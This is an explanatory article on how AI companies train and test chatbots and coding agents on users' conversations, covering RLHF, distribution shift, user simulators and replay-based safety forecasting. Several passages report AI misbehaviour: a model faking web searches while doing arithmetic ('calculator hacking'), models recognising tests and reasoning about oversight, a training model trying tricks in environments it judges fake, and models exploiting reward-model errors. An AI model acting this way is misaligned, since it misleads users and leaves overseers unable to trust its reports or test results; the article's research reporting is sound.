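# Training deployed AI products on their users' interactions, and the safety questions it raises

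## User interaction data and how it differs from web text

User interaction data records what people asked an AI product, what it did, how they reacted and in what setting. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and similar products keep these records, and some use part of them to train later versions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on the conversations people have with it, unless they opt out. This practice raises safety questions because the records that reveal a product's failures also contain private information, and because whoever gives the feedback gains some influence over how the model behaves.

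### The stages of training

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next word. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random, but after enough text it favours "right", "around" or "back". A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, because some web pages consist of questions.

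Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, on a smaller set of data or rewards, to fit it to a purpose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

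Judging an answer takes less work than writing one. For a set of 33,000 prompts the contractors therefore ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would judge a response to be. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Training fits the scores so that the gap between two responses gives the probability that a contractor prefers one to the other:

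$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so even a modest number of rankings provides many comparisons.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs with higher reward. InstructGPT answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. No person looked at the answers during this stage. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from the fine-tuned version it started from, because a model trained too hard against a reward model starts to exploit the reward model's errors.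 Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### One exchange, from the screen to a training example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for code that plots monthly sales, runs it, and replies that the vertical axis needs a label. The chatbot sends a corrected version, and the user clicks a thumbs-up. The click is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives deliberately. The remark about the axis is implicit feedback, which a developer has to infer from what the user does. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a very similar request as its example.

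Raw chat logs are less tidy than the conversations users see on screen. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a large published collection of chatbot records, started from 2,713,695 separate turns, each a request with its reply. The researchers joined these into 1,054,528 conversations by matching message history, IP addresses and browser details. Developers then clean the data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed training prompts that contained personal information, dropped near-duplicates that shared a long opening, and took at most 200 prompts from any one user.

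A developer can use what remains of the sales chart log for training in several ways. The original request and the corrected code together make a fine-tuning example, with the code as the answer to imitate. If the developer keeps both versions of the code and marks the second as better, they form a comparison for training a reward model. The request alone can go into the pool of prompts for reinforcement learning. If the company is still training the same version of the model that left out the label, the log is also on-policy data, so the correction addresses a mistake that this model actually makes. The value of these uses depends on whether the user's reaction means what it appears to mean, which is far from certain.

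### What different products record

A chatbot's log contains messages, uploads and ratings. OpenAI may train on content from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire surrounding conversation can be used for training. Codex has a separate setting for training on full environments, the workspaces where the agent operates.

Code editors collect more information about the user's surroundings. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, offers an assistant named Copilot that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on the interaction data of people with individual plans unless they opted out. The data GitHub lists includes suggestions the programmer accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments,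 file names, the project's structure, how the programmer navigates it, and ratings. A suggestion that a programmer accepts and then edits is unusually informative because the edit shows what the person wanted instead.

A voice assistant's records can include the audio, the transcript and the action that followed, along with the voices of people in the room who never spoke to it. A companion app, a chatbot in the role of friend or partner, can accumulate months of intimate conversation. Home robots also collect data about the home itself. Godwin (2026), in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, warns that even a vacuum cleaner can capture a great deal about a household. The humanoid robot NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with remote operators steering it at first. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo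 o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes the doubts this raises about privacy.

Deciding to record user data is separate from deciding to train on it. A robot vacuum cleaner may need a map of the flat to clean it, and Copilot has to process a private project to suggest code for it. GitHub openly says that interaction data the service needs to run can also be used for training.

### Passive logging and commissioned collection

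All these cases are passive logging, in which customers use a product for their own ends and the record is a by-product. In commissioned collection, a company pays people to record their own activity or use of a product, at home or at work. This practice has grown quickly with the demand for robot training data. The Star's *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (2026) describes a recruitment firm, Instawork, that hands out headbands with phone mounts and pays US$80 for two hours of footage. One recruit went home to wash the dishes, which he "need[ed] to do" anyway. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026) reports that the delivery company pays couriers to film themselves folding clothes or to record an unscripted conversation in Spanish. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, describes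 similar paid filming of domestic work across India.

When data is collected at work, the person recorded may not be the one who sells the recording. Thousands of Indian factory workers wear body cameras whose footage is offered for sale to AI companies, and DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many of them fear surveillance and losing their jobs. Abdullahi (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, relays a Wired report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs to test models. An earlier employer may also have a claim on such files.

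AI companies also train on data from their own employees, who fall somewhere between customers and hired recorders. Meta told staff in April 2026 that a tool would record their computer use on a list of work apps and websites, so that models could learn things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. According to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), Meta told employees in a memo that they could help simply by doing their daily work. GitHub had already trained Copilot on Microsoft employees' interactions. It reports that programmers then accepted Copilot's suggestions more often in several languages, but its announcement gives no figures.

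Commissioned footage and customer logs are poor substitutes for each other. A film of someone loading a dishwasher shows the setting in detail, but it doesn't include a model's reply or anyone's reaction to one. It is more like the example answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT than like a chat log.

### Four sources of training data

The table compares user data with the main alternatives. "Synthetic" data is text that a model generates, including the output of user simulators, which are language models that play the user.

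| | Web text | Paid annotators | Synthetic or simulated data | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and for whom | Authors, for readers they will mostly never meet | Contractors, for a developer, under instructions | A model, to a developer's specification | People with a task of their own, for the product |
| The model's replies and the reaction to them | Rarely, apart from chats that people post | Replies, with a verdict from someone who usually did not need the answer | Replies, with a reaction that another model may invent | Both, and the reaction comes from the person who asked |
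| The setting | What the author chose to describe | Little in written tasks, a great deal in commissioned footage | Invented | Often: earlier messages, files, nearby code, sometimes a room |
| Privacy | Already public, though often about other people | Low for written tasks, high for footage of homes | Usually low, unless real personal details went into it | High |
| Permission | Seldom any from the author; site owners can block some crawlers | A contract and a payment | No user to ask, unless real logs served as raw material | Terms of use, with a choice to opt in or out, or no choice |

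These types of data overlap. InstructGPT combined customers' prompts with contractors' judgments, and OpenAI may generate synthetic prompts from information it already holds. Simulated users would remove most of the privacy problem if they behaved like real ones, but real users have proved hard to imitate.

The second row shows the deepest difference from web text. Web authors finish a page before anyone reads it, and their readers are strangers who can't ask what they meant, so they supply the context, fix the sentences and delete the drafts. Someone typing to a chatbot has little reason to take such care, because a vague request wastes only a few seconds and the next message can correct it. Zhao and colleagues found that real requests are often not explicit and need more than one round. One of their examples reads "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which leaves the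 chatbot to work out the question. Another user asked whether a Chinese phrase was a compliment and in the next message asked for the equation of a circle.

Some web text resembles user interaction data. Forums are full of muddled questions and blunt corrections, and ShareGPT contains 94,145 conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. But a correction on a forum usually concerns another person's mistake, and people post the chats they think are worth showing. Corrections are routine in ordinary logs. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. The true share is probably lower, since most of those conversations came from an earlier set whose compilers had selected exchanges containing feedback.

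### From InstructGPT to public collections

People seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, so contractors wrote the prompts used to train OpenAI's first InstructGPT model, basing some on the uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI released the model to customers in early 2021 and could then collect real instructions from them. Ouyang and colleagues used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and excluded traffic from customers' finished products. They did this to ensure consent, since an alert told users each time they switched to an InstructGPT model that their prompts could help train future versions.

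These prompts, over 96% of them in English, were very different from the datasets researchers had been training on. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification and question-answering, the main tasks in academic datasets. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is trained on and those it encounters in use. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time over those of a GPT-3 model trained on FLAN, a compilation of academic tasks. The prompts explain only part of that result, because InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning and the FLAN model was not. The FLAN model did only slightly worse than a version of InstructGPT trained with fine-tuning alone.

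InstructGPT's training also left out customers' reactions to the answers. Customers supplied requests, but contractors judged the responses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the customer intended. Records of how users reacted stayed largely inside companies until two academic groups ran free chatbots to collect and publish such records.

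*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released one million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 internet addresses. The conversations came from a website where people could chat with one model or put the same question to two and vote on the answers. Visitors needed no account and consented by accepting the terms of use. The site's public rankings of models kept them coming back. The dataset does not include the votes, so researchers have to look for feedback in the messages.

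WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had to agree to data collection and then separately confirm that their data could be published or shared. The public version has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, in 68 languages. English accounts for 53% of turns, and about 41% of conversations have more than one exchange. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in the later traffic that looked like non-conversational activity, so it used only conversations from before September 2024.

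*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) presents its findings about individual WildChat users with caution, because only a hashed IP address and a rough location link each user's conversations.

People used the two sites for different reasons, so a model trained on one collection would learn to serve different users from a model trained on the other. Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS-Chat-1M as a place where users test models, with shorter conversations and more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to everyday needs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions. This somewhat overstates the difference, since the LMSYS site also offered ordinary chat with a single model, and nearly half of the conversations were with one model, Vicuna-13B. The topics also differ. Zheng and colleagues found that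 coding and software was the most common topic in their LMSYS sample, whereas help with writing accounted for 62% of a sample of English conversations in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, showed a cluster of WildChat users writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### What OpenAI discloses

Companies keep their commercial logs private, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose or have to publish about them. OpenAI lists three main sources of training data for its models: freely accessible internet content, information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It says it also increasingly uses synthetic data in some training processes. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the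 datasets at trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments (or their equivalents in images and sound) that a model processes, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. Neither document gives the share of each source, and both group customers' chats with example answers written by contractors, so outsiders cannot work out how much of ChatGPT's training data comes from its users.

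## Why a product's own users are hard to replace

Instead of using its users' data, a company could write its own test questions, hire people to supply good answers, or have a language model play the customer. But these substitutes differ from real use, and a model that does well on them may do worse with real people.

### One model, two averages

A model's average performance depends on which requests go into the average. Let $\ell(f,x)$ be the loss of a model $f$ on a request $x$, a number that is larger the worse the response. Let $P$ be the distribution of requests in a developer's test and $Q$ the distribution in live use. The two average losses are

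$$L_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\ell(f,x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(f,x)]$$

Both expressions use the same model and loss. Distribution shift means $P$ and $Q$ differ, and it is harmful when $L_Q$ is much larger than $L_P$.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a shop's chatbot succeeds on 90% of complete requests, such as "cancel order 4417 and refund my card", and on 50% of terse ones, such as "cancel it". The developer's test contains 10% terse requests, but 60% of customers' requests are terse. The success rates are then

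$$\text{test: } 0.9\times 0.90+0.1\times 0.50=0.86 \qquad \text{live: } 0.4\times 0.90+0.6\times 0.50=0.66$$

The whole 20-point gap comes from the different mix of requests, since the chatbot is no worse at either kind than it was in the test.

A test with the wrong mix of requests also misleads the developer about what to improve next. Raising success on complete requests from 90% to 95% adds 4.5 points to the test score but only 2 points to live success. Raising success on terse requests from 50% to 60% adds only 1 point to the test score but 6 points to live success.

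Someone who knew that 60% of live requests were terse could predict the 66% by reweighting the test results, without collecting more data. But the share of terse requests usually has to come from logs, and reweighting doesn't help with kinds of requests that are missing from the test.

It is unclear how much incomplete requests reduce models' performance in practice. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), researchers gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance on six kinds of task fell by 39% on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. But the users were simulated, and *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that they were unrealistically passive because they never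 corrected a model's wrong assumption. Real users often make such corrections, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to live use, and settling the dispute requires knowing how real people behave.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In a task with many steps, the model causes some of the distribution shift itself, because each action affects what it encounters next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose such a program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encounters. The expert seldom gets into trouble, so the training data contain few examples of getting out of it. After one mistake, the program may face situations unlike any it has seen and keep making mistakes until the task ends.

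Over $T$ steps, the expected cost of these errors can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$, whereas the expected cost of isolated mistakes would be only about $T\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, $T\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 4. The larger number is an upper bound, and a program that can easily recover from its errors stays well below it. In the earlier notation, $P$ now describes the situations the expert encounters and $Q$ those the program encounters. This case is harder because $Q$ changes whenever the program does, so no dataset collected in advance can cover it.

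Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first trains on the expert's own runs. It then performs the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation the program reached. The program trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the expert can quickly recover from the program's mistakes, the expected cost grows only in proportion to $T$. The method outperformed earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

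The same reasoning applies to conversations. When a chatbot misreads a request, the user's next message responds to that particular misreading. Logs from an older model contain people's responses to that model's mistakes, some of which the new model no longer makes, but no responses to the new model's new mistakes. This is the main argument for on-policy data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives it as one reason why Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, releases retrained versions of its Composer model as often as every five hours.

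On-policy data need not involve users, though. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair software, with a larger model as the teacher. Student and teacher took turns at random within each task, and the teacher supplied the right next step for every situation they reached. The teacher took fewer turns as training went on. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, 3.6 points more than the best rival method. That method also trained on situations the student had reached, and both did better than imitating the teacher's successful runs.

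On-policy training needs the current model's behaviour and a competent source of corrections. A stronger model can point out a badly chosen command, but it is less able to correct a misunderstanding of what a user wanted, because only that user knows for certain.

### Replacing simulated customers with people

User simulators are meant to fill this gap, and developers use them widely for testing and training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do this using τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents at an airline and a retailer. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the agent a database and company rules to follow. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program checks at the end whether the database contains what it should.

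Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customer in 165 of these tasks. Three separate groups covered the full set, always with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Participants rated the conversation and judged whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers compared the participants' messages and ratings with those of 31 simulators.

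The User-Sim Index summarises the comparison on a scale from 0 to 100. It averages six scores. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, the amount of information in each message, how users express and resolve uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Another compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and human customers, and the last compares their ratings. For each behavioural measure, with value $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, the score is

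$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Equal values score 100. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. Comparing one group of participants with another gave an index of 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0.

Simulated customers were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages when it played the customer, compared with 15.3% for people. A simulator would often give a full name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person might give only a first name and say they wanted to return something. People got angry about fees, while simulators tended to politely try another approach. This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

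The simulators' ratings were inflated too. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people in judging task completion. Better instructions didn't readily fix the simulators' behaviour. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its habits became more human-like and others less so.

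However, the participants were also playing a role. They were paid, mostly English-speaking Americans with no real flight to lose, and they talked to only one agent. Customers with their own money at stake might be less patient or read the agent's replies more carefully. The study shows that simulators differ from people playing customers, but not how much either differs from real customers.

### Comparisons with real logs

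Two studies from May 2026 avoided role-play by comparing simulators with records of actual use. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. A language model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with a chatbot. Another model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

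If $R(c)$ is the share of real conversations in group $c$ and $S(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{JS}(R,S)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c R(c)\log\frac{R(c)}{M(c)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c S(c)\log\frac{S(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\frac{R+S}{2}$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions match. Real users with similar goals differed from one another by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The closest simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, nearly nine times the coding baseline. For writing, it differed by 0.466. Only UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat itself, came closer on writing, at 0.411. In coding, Gemini seldom reproduced users' terse, businesslike messages, and it added greetings and thanks that real users rarely included.

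In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) covered more topics but fewer conversations. They compared about 1,000 dialogues selected from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in 16 areas including health, travel and job applications, with the output of seven simulation methods on eight dimensions. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while simulators that worked from a prompt averaged between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also revealed more about their supposed lives, expressed more joy and gave far more positive feedback, so a developer relying on them would have few examples of dissatisfied users. UserLM came closest to real behaviour on most dimensions, partly because some of the test dialogues came from the collection it was trained on.

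Both comparisons probably overstate the simulators' shortcomings somewhat. The WildChat users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to other, mostly newer models, and people complain less when they get better answers. But the difference in politeness and length is too large for better answers to explain all of it, and it agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found when they held the agent fixed.

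Simulators can improve when they are trained on real users' messages. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied simulated users of a conversational search engine. A model prompted to act as a user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No prompt they tried brought the score below 0.85. When they fine-tuned the simulator on real users' messages, the score fell to 0.45, and human readers could not tell the simulated dialogues from real ones either.

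The added realism changed the test results. On turns where real users' queries found nothing relevant, the prompted simulator's queries still found a relevant passage 57% of the time, so tests using it missed failures that real users would have encountered. The fine-tuned simulator showed no detectable bias. A company that wants realistic simulated users may therefore need records of real users to build them, and will presumably need new records as users' habits change.

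*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomized study in which members of the public used language models to work through medical scenarios. The models usually did better on exam-style questions about the same topics than they did with people, and their results on the questions were largely unrelated to their results with people. They also did better with simulated patients than with human participants, and the simulated results only weakly predicted which conversations would go wrong.

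### What the user's own setting adds

Much of a request's meaning depends on context the user doesn't state. "Fix the failing test" depends on the project, and "same as last month, but for Leeds" depends on an earlier conversation. Users leave this context out because they expect the product to have it. A log from a working product can include the files, the tools the model called and the errors those tools returned. If a programmer stops an agent as it starts to edit the wrong file, the log can also show where the work went wrong, which a rating of the finished result would not.

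Developers can imitate such settings, with effort. OpenAI tried this for its coding agent Codex, using about 120,000 sessions from its own employees. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict. Another model then saw a real and an imitated continuation and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

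The researchers next gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The imitation now passed for real in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. An artificial setting can therefore be very convincing, but building one in this experiment required detailed records of real work.

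An unconvincing environment can distort training as well as testing. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says a model sometimes works out that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks that it would not try in the product. Cursor therefore makes its training environments resemble users' computers as closely as it can.

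### Safety tests built from real conversations

The strongest safety reason for keeping real conversations is their use in testing. Before a release, developers usually run prompts written by hand, generated with a model or chosen because they caused trouble before. These tests work well for known dangers, but they can miss failures nobody thought of and give little idea of how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. A model may also recognise them as tests and behave better than usual.

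OpenAI researchers first wrote about an alternative in 2025 and published a full study in June 2026. Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Other models check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content that OpenAI's rules forbid and lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release, and OpenAI can compare the two once the model is out. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

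Replaying conversations can reveal failures that nobody has written a test for. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI did not catch this before release, but an automated audit found it when the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations from before its release. They describe this as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

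The method also predicted changes between models. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for predictions based on OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts. Those difficult prompts also came from real users, so the comparison shows the benefit of a representative sample over a selected one, but provides little evidence about whether real prompts work better than invented ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

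The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Overall, they were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as with the previous model, though they did better on most of the categories that changed substantially. The worst forecast put calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI calls these forecasts pre-registered. Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the real rates, but they included a technical update made after GPT-5.4 came out, so they weren't strictly pre-release predictions.

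The evidence on whether models recognise tests is clearer. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, and the clues were exam-style questions and instructions to produce a particular file. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about being under oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% to 76% of the conventional alignment tests. These figures show that replayed conversations remove most of the clues, but they do not measure how much conventional tests mislead, because a model can recognise a test and still behave normally.

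Researchers outside the company can try the same thing with public data, but the company that sells a model still has the best evidence about how it will behave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent OpenAI models. The results gave a rough idea of which failures were common or rare in ChatGPT, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is another case of distribution shift, because WildChat contains few conversations of that sort.

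A company can test a model on replayed conversations without training on them. Testing still needs access to private records and raises some of the same consent questions, but it doesn't give users direct influence over the model's behaviour. Training on the same conversations would also spoil them as a test, since the model could do well on them without doing well on new ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it, and the same precaution makes sense here.

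### Where other data work as well or better

Users matter much less where a program can check the answer. A coding model can attempt a repair thousands of times, and the developer can run the project's own tests on each attempt. The attempts come from the current model, so they are on-policy, and the results are available at once. Li and colleagues trained student models on 2,338 software tasks of this kind without any customers. Jackson and colleagues, who have a commercial reason to praise user data, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They write that simulated coding environments have "worked very well" and remain the main way to train coding models.

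Cursor's Composer 2 followed this pattern. According to the interview published by Sequoia Capital, the company started from an openly available model, trained it further on a large amount of code, and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that could last around 50 turns. The reward might depend on whether the code compiled or on another model's judgement.

Expert demonstrations can teach a model things that its users don't know. Users' reactions to a legal or medical answer mainly show whether it seemed good. A patient can say that an explanation was confusing, for example, but usually can't tell that the diagnosis was wrong. A specialist can take the time to write a good answer, as the contractors who wrote example answers for InstructGPT could.

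Synthetic data and simulators are also useful for comparing systems, even when they misjudge how well each one will do in practice. The simulated searchers in AUTOSIM ranked search systems much as human assessors did, including when the researchers removed the simulated user's personality. Sheahan and Carroll found similar agreement in safety testing when they had a model judge 15 models' replies to WildChat prompts and compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. For the 11 models in both sets, the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that both methods may simply reflect a model's general quality, but a developer who only wants to know which of two versions is safer may not need private logs.

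Automatic checks are limited because someone must decide beforehand what counts as success. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's checking program marked as failures. They thought it had failed, or succeeded only in part, in 33% of those the program passed. Participants can be mistaken, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks, but the disagreement is large enough that a passed check shouldn't be assumed to mean a satisfied customer. Passing a check and satisfying the customer are nearly the same for a task like sorting a list correctly, but a program can check very little about a condolence letter.

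User data also add little when they repeat what the model already does well. In the shop chatbot example, another million complete requests would help less than a few thousand terse ones. Logs can't help much with a feature nobody has used yet, because they only show what people asked of the old product. They are also a poor source of rare disasters. OpenAI's method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Developers still have to invent situations to see what the model does in those cases.

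## Turning follow-up messages and edits into training signals

Only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, according to an estimate cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), but many more write another message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. They found that 26.5% were retries of an earlier request that included feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

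These messages contain no score, so a developer has to turn them into something a model can train on. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example useful for comparing the methods. A user asks whether water is wet and tells the chatbot to answer with YES or NO. The chatbot replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

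### Labelling the follow-up

The simplest method reduces the objection to a label. Liu and colleagues use one category for praise and four for complaints: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points out a mistake and explains how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. The objection about water fits both the first and third kinds of complaint, but the label is negative either way. Training then makes replies that drew praise more likely and those that drew complaints less likely. The KTO method can do this with single labelled replies, so the developer doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

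A label covers the whole reply, so training penalises the word "YES" along with the three words that followed, even though "YES" was exactly what the user wanted.

Some labels are also poor measures of quality. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) trained a social chatbot on signals such as the length and mood of people's later messages. Human evaluators found improvements overall. But optimising for long conversations could make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, presumably because people also write back when something annoys them. Optimising for positive reactions could reduce this behaviour.

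Even people who read the whole conversation don't always agree on the label. For their 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first, and two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the two annotators agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.70 for deciding whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for classifying it as praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 for the full set of categories.

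Automatic labelling was much worse. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini instructions with worked examples, and it detected feedback with 81% accuracy in short extracts chosen because they contained feedback. In complete conversations, accuracy fell to 42%. The model found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was especially hard to identify, and only about a quarter of the messages the model labelled as praise were correctly labelled.

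These figures are rough. Liu and colleagues report 55% accuracy in complete conversations for the harder task of separating praise, complaints and neither. Merging praise and complaints into one category can only remove errors, so the 42% and the 55% can't both be based on the same set of labels. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small, and a current model would probably do better.

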